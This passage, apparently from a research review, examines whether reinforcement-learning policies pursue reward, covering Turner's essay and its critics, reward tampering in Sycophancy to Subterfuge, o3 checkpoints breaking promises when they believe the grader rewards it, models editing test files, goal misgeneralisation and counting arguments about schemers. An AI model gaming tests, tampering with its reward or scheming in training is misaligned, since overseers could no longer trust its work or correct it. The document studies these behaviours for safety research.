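| Mikulik and colleagues, small tasks | Computed optimum | Near-optimal | Not tested | Optimal only if the old assumptions still hold |
| Wurgaft and colleagues, collections of tasks | Two ideal predictors | Short of the optimum while the network generalises | Not tested | Better with many training tasks |
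| Kalai and colleagues, pretraining | Local minimum of the loss | A good fit still produces falsehoods | Not covered | Not covered |
| Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues, Go | An opponent that wins | Superhuman, but distance from the optimum unknown | Far from optimal | Poor against new attacks |
| Yue and colleagues, and Khatri and colleagues, reasoning | Many attempts, or a better recipe | Probably well short of the optimum | Not tested | Not the main question |
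| ARC Prize, unfamiliar games | Human players | Not tested | Not tested | Very strong with one harness, much weaker with the other |

Only the first row directly shows a policy close to a known optimum, and the tasks there are small enough to solve with a formula. To establish that capable systems are near-optimal, researchers would have to show the same for systems whose optimum nobody can calculate. The Go results show that even enormous skill does not establish that a policy is near-optimal, and Go has an agreed definition of winning, which most language model tasks lack.

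## Whether a trained policy pursues its reward

A policy can score well because it aims at its score, or because it aims at something else that earned a high score in training. We can't tell which from how far it falls short of the optimum. Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people had been treating the first explanation as true by definition.

The term "reward optimiser" comes from the essay. A reward optimiser who finds pizza rewarding would prefer the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. A policy can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

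According to Turner, it is not true by definition that training on reward produces a reward optimiser. Turner also makes a stronger claim, predicting that policies trained by deep reinforcement learning won't primarily value their reward. Most of the objections are to this prediction.

### What reward does in training

Turner starts from the update rule. In the formula for language models given earlier, the reward enters only through the weights $Z_i$, which scale the push towards each sampled response. The network needn't observe the reward, and the formula contains no instruction to seek more of it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which has pleasant associations, with "cognition-updater".

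The next premise is about what the update strengthens. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is probably processing the trash, the can and the position of its arm, so the update mostly strengthens ways of handling trash. Turner first stated this as a general rule, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew the rule in November 2022, saying it was not true in general. The essay now makes the looser claim that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

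The third premise is about selection. Suppose an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training that selects for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. (Turner also cites evolution, which selected for reproduction without producing people who aim at it.)

The gradient formula for a single choice makes the point precise. Treat two ways of deciding as two actions. In a share $p$ of episodes the policy works out what will earn reward and does that, and otherwise it just tries to do the task. If these succeed at rates $s_r$ and $s_t$, the push towards deciding by reward is

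$$p\,(1-p)\,(s_r - s_t).$$

When $s_r$ and $s_t$ are equal, training favours neither kind of policy, however long it lasts. To show that training favours policies that aim at reward, one therefore has to explain why $s_r$ would be higher than $s_t$.

Turner's prediction also depends on other arguments, including one about the order in which the robot learns things. By the time the robot understands the button, it has probably already learned to care about trash. It can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash, so it avoids the button. Turner thinks people usually avoid chasing reward for its own sake for much the same reason.

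Turner also responds to the argument from convergence theorems. Value iteration carries the value of a large reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it. Turner writes that a brain that worked this way would send a person across the world to take cocaine. The convergence guarantee requires values for all those states and actions, and a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. Large networks fail to meet the same condition on exploration.

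A note added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, rather than learning to predict what each action would lead to and searching through those predictions. Current language models are mostly trained with methods of this kind, so the limit doesn't exclude them.

### When it pays to predict reward

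An early critic of the essay argued that $s_r$ will be higher for any system that understands its situation well. Suppose one coding task in ten has a faulty test that rejects correct programs. A policy that always writes correct software passes 90% of the time, while one that works out what each test accepts could pass every time, a gap of 0.1. The second policy doesn't need to find an unusual exploit, because the faults are in ordinary training tasks. The critic considers the higher score a strong reason in itself to expect gradient descent to find such a policy.

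Turner replied that this explains why gradient descent should find the policy but not how it would find it. An agent must compute something that distinguishes exits from walls to be rewarded for leaving mazes, but it doesn't similarly need to compute the contents of the memory cell that stores its reward.

The critic had anticipated part of this reply by pointing to GPT-3, an early large language model. Its parameters began as random numbers, yet it came to use the meanings of words as well as statistical associations between them, so gradient descent can evidently build computations that a network didn't start with. Turner answered that GPT-3 learned from the correct next word at every step, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning learns only from what it tries.

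They also disagreed about agents that can foresee the effects of training. In Turner's example, an agent has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze to protect its interest in raspberries. Another reader objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward of 100, and that planning programs in this position go for the blueberry. Turner's example requires an agent that foresees the effects of training and has values that come from earlier rewards. People who avoid drugs seem to have both, but it's less clear that a program built to plan for reward would.

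The formula partly supports both sides. With a gap of 0.1 and a step size of $\eta$, a policy that starts out deciding by reward in one episode in a hundred takes about $540/\eta$ steps to do so in half of all episodes. A policy that starts at one in a million takes about $5 \times 10^6/\eta$ steps. These figures assume exact gradients and fixed success rates. Deciding by reward has an advantage in both cases, but in the second the engineers may well end training before it reaches half of episodes. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often the starting model already reasons about reward.

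### Systems that plan

Turner's argument covers only model-free methods, so it leaves out systems that search. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search follows promising lines of play and passes the results back up the tree.

One critic argues that a game-playing system that combines a network with search plainly does optimise its reward. With unlimited search, the true results at the ends of the games would replace the network's estimates, so on this view the network is just a cache that reduces the amount of search needed. Programs of this kind also behave as the critic would expect: when ahead at Go, they give up territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends only on whether they win, not by how much.

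Turner disagrees because a real search stops early and relies on the network's learned estimates, which may track something that was only correlated with reward. Turner would accept the critic's description if most of the system's skill came from searching directly on the reward signal.

Even very long searches didn't reliably correct KataGo's misplaced confidence about the ring of stones, so the learned estimate can still determine who wins at any practical amount of search. But KataGo was estimating its chance of winning, so the critic can fairly say that it pursued its reward and made mistakes. Its losses support Turner's account of the mechanism without showing that the program aimed at anything other than winning.

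A language model trained with policy gradients can still plan if it reasons in text, because it can write out what an action would lead to before taking it. If it has also learned to predict what the grader will accept, it can plan for reward without a separate search program.

### Models that already know about reward

Unlike the robot with the trash can, which starts with no knowledge of buttons, a language model has been trained on textbooks about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

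In December 2025 Turner gave up an old argument, which held that a system would have to seek reward early in training for reward to become its main goal, but wouldn't yet know that reward exists. Pretrained models do know this, so Turner now accepts that reasoning about reward could be present at the start and that training could strengthen it.

Turner gives two more reasons for thinking reward optimisation is more likely than it seemed in 2022. The idea that clever AIs pursue reward is common in pretraining text, and a model that classes itself as a clever AI may behave that way. Language models have also proved easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimiser could probably get one by instructing a model to optimise reward, or by training it on examples produced under that instruction. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce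 a reward optimiser spontaneously.

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models in more detail how the two ways of deciding compete. It sorts every attempt at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own level of skill, which improves with use, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. Either kind can eventually reach a perfect score. Even a policy with no concept of reward could do so by memorising the right actions for every training environment.

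In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win out if it starts with an advantage and keeps it for long enough, or if it starts level with the alternative and improves faster. Training on many environments can change the outcome, because the habit of asking what the grader checks is useful in all of them and practice at it accumulates, while a trick for one maze may be useless in the next. Under this model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough extra diversity can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start.

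The prediction depends on the model's assumptions, chiefly that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. The essay says these may be unrealistic and proposes testing them with experiments on small trained models. A reader pointed out that the model also ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If knowing what the grader rewards helps only once a policy can do the task, it may be easier just to get better at the task.

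The paper *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related model with a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution that training reaches can depend heavily on the strategies the policy tries first. Two companies could therefore train on the same reward and get policies with different aims if their models started with different tendencies.

### Gaming a task and tampering with its reward

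"Reward hacking", which people often cite as proof that Turner was wrong, covers two behaviours. One is specification gaming, such as when a coding model passes its unit tests in an unintended way by hardcoding the answers they check for. The other is tampering with the reward itself, such as when the model overwrites the program that calculates its reward so that it always returns the highest number. Turner's prediction is about reward optimisation, of which this kind of tampering is the clearest example.

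A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* illustrates the difference with two disastrous versions of a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The first sets its own reward to infinity. The second leaves its reward function alone and forces the user to exercise forever, which does produce the rewarded measurements.

Specification gaming can also appear before a model has trained on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models on small grid worlds designed for safety research, in which the visible reward omits a hidden safety objective. Before any training on these tasks, the models earned high visible reward but did worse on the hidden objective. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward then reliably increased that reward but didn't improve hidden safety, and sometimes reduced it. Training on this reward can't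 have caused the initial gaming, though earlier training on other rewards may have contributed. A model that only follows the instructions it can see would behave in much the same way.

The best-known test of tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery, and then gave them a chance to edit the code of their own reward function. The models did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view, because the training was meant to lead the models towards tampering and they almost never did it. A critic can answer that any tampering is notable, because the training had never rewarded that act.

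The rarity of tampering is also weak evidence about a policy's motives. A policy could choose every action for the sake of reward and still leave the reward function alone, either because it never practised editing that function or because it expects to be caught. Turner acknowledges that there is no good experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering.

A model's written reasoning can only partly show whether it pursues reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or it may want reward as a means to something else. The 2022 essay argued against a different claim, that a model would want reward for its own sake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) addresses a small part of this problem. In its test, a user claims to be one of the model's graders and makes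 a request. Another model reads the private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a test. This distinguishes mentioning the grader from complying because of the grader, but only if the written reasoning gives the model's real reasons.

### Rewards that measure nothing

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that models such as Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, could become substantially more accurate even when trained on random or wrong rewards. If policies simply pursued reward, training on a meaningless reward should have taught them nothing useful.

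*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) followed up this work with three kinds of false reward:

| Reward | How it marks an answer | What would maximise it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the answer | Anything, since every policy averages 0.5 |
| Inverted | 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right | Answering every question wrongly |
| Majority-incorrect | 1 if the answer matches a wrong answer the model often gives | Repeating that wrong answer |

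Every policy has the same expected score under the random reward, so a model that improves at mathematics can't be getting closer to the maximum. A model that improves at mathematics under either of the other two rewards is moving away from that reward's maximum. In these cases the model clearly didn't learn to pursue the reward.

Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes them to contamination, meaning that the test questions had leaked into the pretraining data, so any disturbance could bring back memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* agrees and searches for the network layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It chooses questions for these tests by assuming that a question had leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of the explanation, so the tests are better evidence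 about how recall works than about how much of the improvement it accounts for.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the training algorithm instead, using data believed not to have leaked. With random rewards, the updates to different responses cancel on average, but the clipping in GRPO can upset this balance. Suppose clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 then has limits of 0.016 and 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach. Once a token's probability passes a limit, only updates that move it back still count. The common token can only pass its lower limit, so these updates always raise its probability. Random rewards can therefore make common tokens more common.

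If a model's usual answer is right more often than not, making it more consistent raises its score. But according to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, the same effect can also lead a model to settle on poor solutions, and it is no replacement for informative rewards.

These results support Turner's weaker claim, that reward acts through updates and need not become a goal. They provide much less evidence about the prediction, because a model cannot learn to seek a random reward and may respond differently to one it can predict and influence.

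### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence against Turner's prediction so far comes from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves differently when it believes its grader rewards something different. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes. This definition includes models that pursue a good grade only as a means to something else.

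The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that describe what the grader prefers. The documents never show an AI acting on the preference, so the model has no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers could not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

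An early version of the test failed. One model, trained beforehand to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents saying that European law preferred a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a certain style and a rival party prefers the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses that style at a rate $a$ and the second at a rate $b$, the measure is

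$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader over the rival. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different target: the grader, users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the correct target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

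They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, while the balance between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some of the longer tasks.

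In a harder test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish a coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

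The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one on a task about falsifying reports. The percentages in the right-hand column are more surprising. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise at the expense of the coding task. It did so even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished, which comes close to choosing reward over the task.

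This evidence has several limitations. The finding of growth during training comes from one run of one model family. Training on the documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. It seems to have done so in the early checkpoint, which then broke promises much less than before under both conditions. Most of the tasks were short, and neither the coding styles nor the promise gave the model a way to raise its reward while ignoring every instruction. One late checkpoint came closer to this when a user asked for an odd number and visible data about the grader showed that it rewarded even ones. The model chose to satisfy the grader, but Højmark and colleagues picked that example by hand.

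They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than editing them. Training in specification gaming seems to have encouraged reward-seeking here, although the two are different.

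### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner has published conditions for conceding the prediction. There must be a published result, from a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication, showing a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three requirements:

- given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward in more than 70% of cases, across a variety of tasks;
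- it came to do so through standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so;
- it tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

Under a stricter version, reinforcement learning alone must be responsible for the result. The result must also appear in a model trained without any text about AI, or persist after the removal of stereotypes about misbehaving AIs, or come with a credible analysis that rules out imitation of those stereotypes.

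None of the experiments above meets all three requirements.

| Experiment | Reliably takes reward over the task | Standard training | Acts on the reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | No, it tampered in under 0.2% of trials | No, earlier tasks encouraged gaming | Yes, in those few trials |
| Højmark and colleagues, late o3 checkpoint | In some short tasks, going by its beliefs about the grader | Yes, until the invented documents | No |
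| Redwood's models | Not tested as a direct choice | Partly, with test files left open to editing | Arguably, by editing the tests |

Redwood's models are the hardest to classify. Unlike hardcoding an answer, editing a test file interferes with the process that assigns the reward, because the reward depends on the tests. But the models edited test files in coding tasks where training had rewarded it, and nobody has shown that they would make the same choice across varied tasks.

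The third requirement also makes the prediction harder to refute than it may sound. A policy that always does what it expects the grader to reward, whatever its developers want, would not count against Turner's prediction as long as it left the reward signal alone. The late o3 checkpoint moved some way towards this. Even if Turner is right that ordinary training won't produce systems that seize their own reward, developers could still end up with systems whose honesty depends on what they think the grader is checking.

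## Policies that score alike in training and act differently later

A training loss is an average over the situations that came up in training, so changing what a policy does in other situations doesn't change the loss. Suppose ten observations never occur in training, and the policy has four possible moves in each. Then $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, about a million, behave identically in training and differ only on those ten observations, so if one gets a perfect training score, they all do. This is called underdetermination, which means that many policies fit the training data and the reward equally well.

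Training shapes how a neural network behaves in new situations because the network uses the same parameters there, but it is hard to predict which learned behaviours will carry over.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left and is rewarded only for reaching the coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. The game is easy enough that standard algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for all levels of this kind, given enough training levels and time.

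In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), agents trained on such levels generally ignored the coin once it lay in a random place, but still dodged the obstacles on their way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. That is only slightly more often than a script that picks at random among moves to the right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time by bumping into it.

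Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but appears to use them for something other than the reward. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent would get stuck or die, and from specification gaming, in which it would earn a high reward. CoinRun rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent earned less reward once the coin moved.

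Whether a policy "appears to use its skills for something" is partly a matter of judgement, so Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the policy pursues some reward function with how probable it is if the policy mechanically follows some fixed rule. Each probability is an average over candidate reward functions or rules, weighted by a prior. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation.

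In a small grid world, one policy kept walking to where the goal used to be. The negative log probability of its path (lower means more probable) was 14.1 if it was pursuing a goal and 30 if it was following a fixed rule, so it counts as pursuing a goal. Another policy had memorised a single route and wandered aimlessly when its starting point changed. Its values were 72 and 69, so the fixed rule fits slightly better. The priors supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

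An agent that runs to the end of a level may be seeking the end wall or just moving right. Each agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave high values to positions beside the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. An actor seeking the positions the critic valued would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Although the reward was for coins, the actor had learned to move right, not to seek the wall.

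Other tests gave similar results. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

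When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. The incentive to do so was weak. If an agent that runs right picks up 59% of randomly placed coins, as in the later study, it misses about 41% of the reward in those levels, or 0.8% of the maximum reward overall. Training moved away from this policy even though many people would call it near-optimal.

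In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around its usual corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. But in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the CoinRun result, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task, and nobody could have worked it out from the reward.

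### Base objectives and learned objectives

The vocabulary for this gap comes largely from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the criterion that training uses to select a policy the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. Some trained networks might search through possible plans and pick those that score well on a criterion represented inside the network. That criterion is the learned objective, which they named the mesa-objective. Training produces it without a programmer writing it down.

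This definition of a learned objective deliberately excludes policies that do no internal search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designers did the searching. Similarly, a policy with no internal search has only a behavioural objective, meaning whatever it appears from outside to be optimising.

Hubinger and colleagues split the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means matching the base objective to what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means matching the learned objective to the base objective. Their example of inner misalignment resembles Turner's red goal. An agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently go to the red objects instead.

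The CoinRun experiment shows that a trained network's behaviour can fit a different objective from the one used in training, but not that the network contains a learned objective. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that goal misgeneralisation can happen without any internal search, and the CoinRun agent may have learned only a strong tendency to move right.

Even a network that does search might not behave as its internal criterion suggests. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for $N$ plans, scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the lowest. Its internal criterion is to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. As $N$ grows, they expect the planner to find plans that fool the scorer, such as cleaning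 the operating theatre forever and never operating. They doubt it would arrive at blackmailing the administrators. This is a thought experiment, and a single round of random proposals is close to the weakest kind of search, but it does show that the criterion alone is not enough to predict the behaviour.

### What picks among the candidates

Inductive bias is everything that makes a training run favour one policy over another with an equal score. A toy version of the red-door problem has few enough numbers that we can see several kinds of inductive bias at once.

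Suppose a network gives each object a score of $w_1 \times \text{red} + w_2 \times \text{door}$, where "red" and "door" are 1 if the object has that property and 0 if not. The loss on a door is the square of the score's shortfall below 1, or zero if the score is 1 or more. If every door is red, the gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. If both start at zero, they both end at 0.5. The table compares that run with four variations, all of which reach zero loss.

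| Training run | Score for a blue door | Score for a red object that is not a door |
|---|---|---|
| Weights start at zero, red doors only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on red starts at 0.6, red doors only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Network registers red twice as strongly (2 instead of 1), red doors only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blue doors first, then red doors | 1 | 0 |
| Red doors first, then blue doors | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the initial weights determine the outcome. In the third, the network relies more on whichever feature is easier for it to learn, a crude version of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. The last two rows use the same data in different orders. A network trained on blue doors first has no error left to correct when the red ones arrive, so it never learns to use colour. A network trained on red doors first learns to favour red, and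 the later blue doors don't reverse this.

In real networks, the factors don't all matter equally in every case. The CoinRun agents behaved the same way across several random sets of initial weights, so chance differences in those weights don't explain why the agents moved to the right. Something about the network, the training algorithm or the levels made that behaviour easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learned proxies tend to be simpler than the intended goal, or to provide more frequent feedback, as the keys did.

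A language model starts reinforcement learning with many habits from pretraining. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning preserves most of them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of answers. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty to keep the model's outputs close to those of the original. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their ability on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal.

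Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, so among all the policies that solve the task, it tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a network sees a handwritten 4 and has to name any even digit. (They used a task like this, but the numbers here are invented.) At first it answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time and "3" 20% of the time. Always answering "8" would earn a perfect score. So would answering "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25% of the time, which removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the two correct ones. This second policy is closer to the starting one, with a KL divergence of 0.22 from it, compared with 1.61 for the first.

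Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under some regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting policy. The theorem idealises the updates. The plain softmax gradient from the section on convergence pushes each answer in proportion to its probability, so "4" would become more likely relative to "8". By the time the network was right 99% of the time, the ratio of "4" to "8" would have gone from 3:1 to about 10:1. Training doesn't end up at "always 8" with either kind of update.

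Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it penalises wrong answers. A version that only reinforced correct samples stayed about as close as GRPO did, and an offline method with penalties did not, which suggests that the cause is training on the model's own samples. The KL divergence from the starting model predicted how much a model forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 in the digit task and 0.71 in the language models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found something consistent with this in Qwen and Llama models, whose internal features changed less under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning on the same data. All of these models are small by current standards, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

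If training keeps a policy close to its starting model, the starting model is a better guide than the reward to how the policy behaves outside the training tasks. That is reassuring when the starting model behaves well, but training would also tend to preserve any bad habit that the reward doesn't affect.

### Can counting policies predict anything?

Some researchers have tried to use underdetermination to predict which kind of policy training will produce. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, made this kind of argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves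 nearly all of them, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers with high reward, and other things being equal, training should find one.

Belrose and Pope parody this argument by saying that, on the same reasoning, networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else, since there are far more ways to be wrong on unseen examples than right. They cite a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, each with 19,999 possible answers. The network learned to add, even though the share of functions fitting all 992 examples that also get at least half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute.

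The network's design doesn't rule out the bad functions, either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained image classifiers to be almost perfect on the training images but near chance on new ones. Many of these networks were close, in parameter space, to one found by ordinary training that scored 98.5% on new images.

So a raw count predicts very little. What matters is how likely training is to end at each candidate. Call this probability $w(f)$ for policy $f$, and let $B$ be the set of unwanted policies and $G$ the set of wanted ones, all with equally good training scores. Then

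$$\Pr(\text{unwanted}) = \frac{\sum_{f \in B} w(f)}{\sum_{f \in B} w(f) + \sum_{f \in G} w(f)}.$$

Suppose training could produce one wanted policy or any of a million unwanted ones, each of which takes $k$ more bits to describe, and each extra bit halves a policy's chance of being produced. With the same million unwanted policies, the chance of getting one of them is about 0.1% if $k$ is 30 and 99.9% if $k$ is 10. The odds are even when $k$ is about 20.

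The central dispute is over which of the policies that score alike in training a network is likely to learn, and both sides rely on an assumption about this. The counting argument assumes that unwanted policies have a large total probability, however small the probability of each. Belrose and Pope, who put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, must assume that the network's prior is concentrated on policies that also behave well outside training.

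Hubinger and others defended a corrected version of the argument in the discussion that followed the essay. They agreed that simpler policies should count for more, but didn't think the optimistic conclusion followed. One defender pointed out that a short description can leave many details unspecified. There are $2^k$ ways to fill in $k$ extra bits, and if each resulting policy has $2^{-k}$ times the weight of a policy without those bits, together they weigh as much as that one policy. Weighting by simplicity would then stop networks from memorising sums, but we would learn little from it about their goals.

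Another reader pointed out that in CoinRun, astronomically many strange policies would fit the 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin and do something useless elsewhere, yet the agents went for the coin. This is a fair objection to predicting what training produces just by counting the policies that fit. The defender replied that a CoinRun agent can't scheme, whereas an AI that understands it is in training could earn full reward whatever its goal, so no set of training levels would expose it. Such an AI also has to keep track of both its real plan and its act, which takes extra computation, so a prior that favours fast computation would count against it. Nobody has measured how much extra computation this takes in a very capable network.

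The results on overfitting don't show that policies which score alike in training will act alike later. The addition network was tested on more problems of the same kind, whereas moving the coin gave the agents a different kind of problem, and they defaulted to a simple policy that was wrong. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that test scores track training scores even on fairly different data. But a bias towards simple policies helps only when the wanted policy is simpler than the alternatives.

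### The same reward under different prompts

With language models, researchers can keep the rewarded behaviour the same and change only the wording of the training prompt. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to game tests in its production training environments. When the training prompt presented gaming as acceptable, the models misbehaved less in other situations.

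Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, study this technique in simpler settings. In one of them, the training signal favoured playful, brief answers, but the researchers wanted only the playfulness. With neutral prompts, the model would have learned both traits. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful but hardly any briefer once the request was removed. A model that is already brief because the prompt asks for it has little left to learn about being brief. The researchers could predict a prompt's effect on training from how strongly it brought out the trait beforehand.

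A trait that is absent by default may still appear under other prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models were trained on examples of insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The training prompt called the model "a malicious, evil assistant", and afterwards the model showed no such malice by default. Telling it "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. A test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed this.

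Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, got the opposite effect from a similar change. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those answers, kept 146 honest ones that they had checked by hand, and trained the model on these without the encouraging prompt.

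On new problems of the same kind, the model then gamed the tests significantly more often than before any training. When the encouraging prompt was left in during training, gaming went down. In both cases, every final answer in the training data was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. With the prompt removed, the model was learning to think about passing tests without being asked. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. Turner, who mentored the project, had suggested that perfect labels might not be enough.

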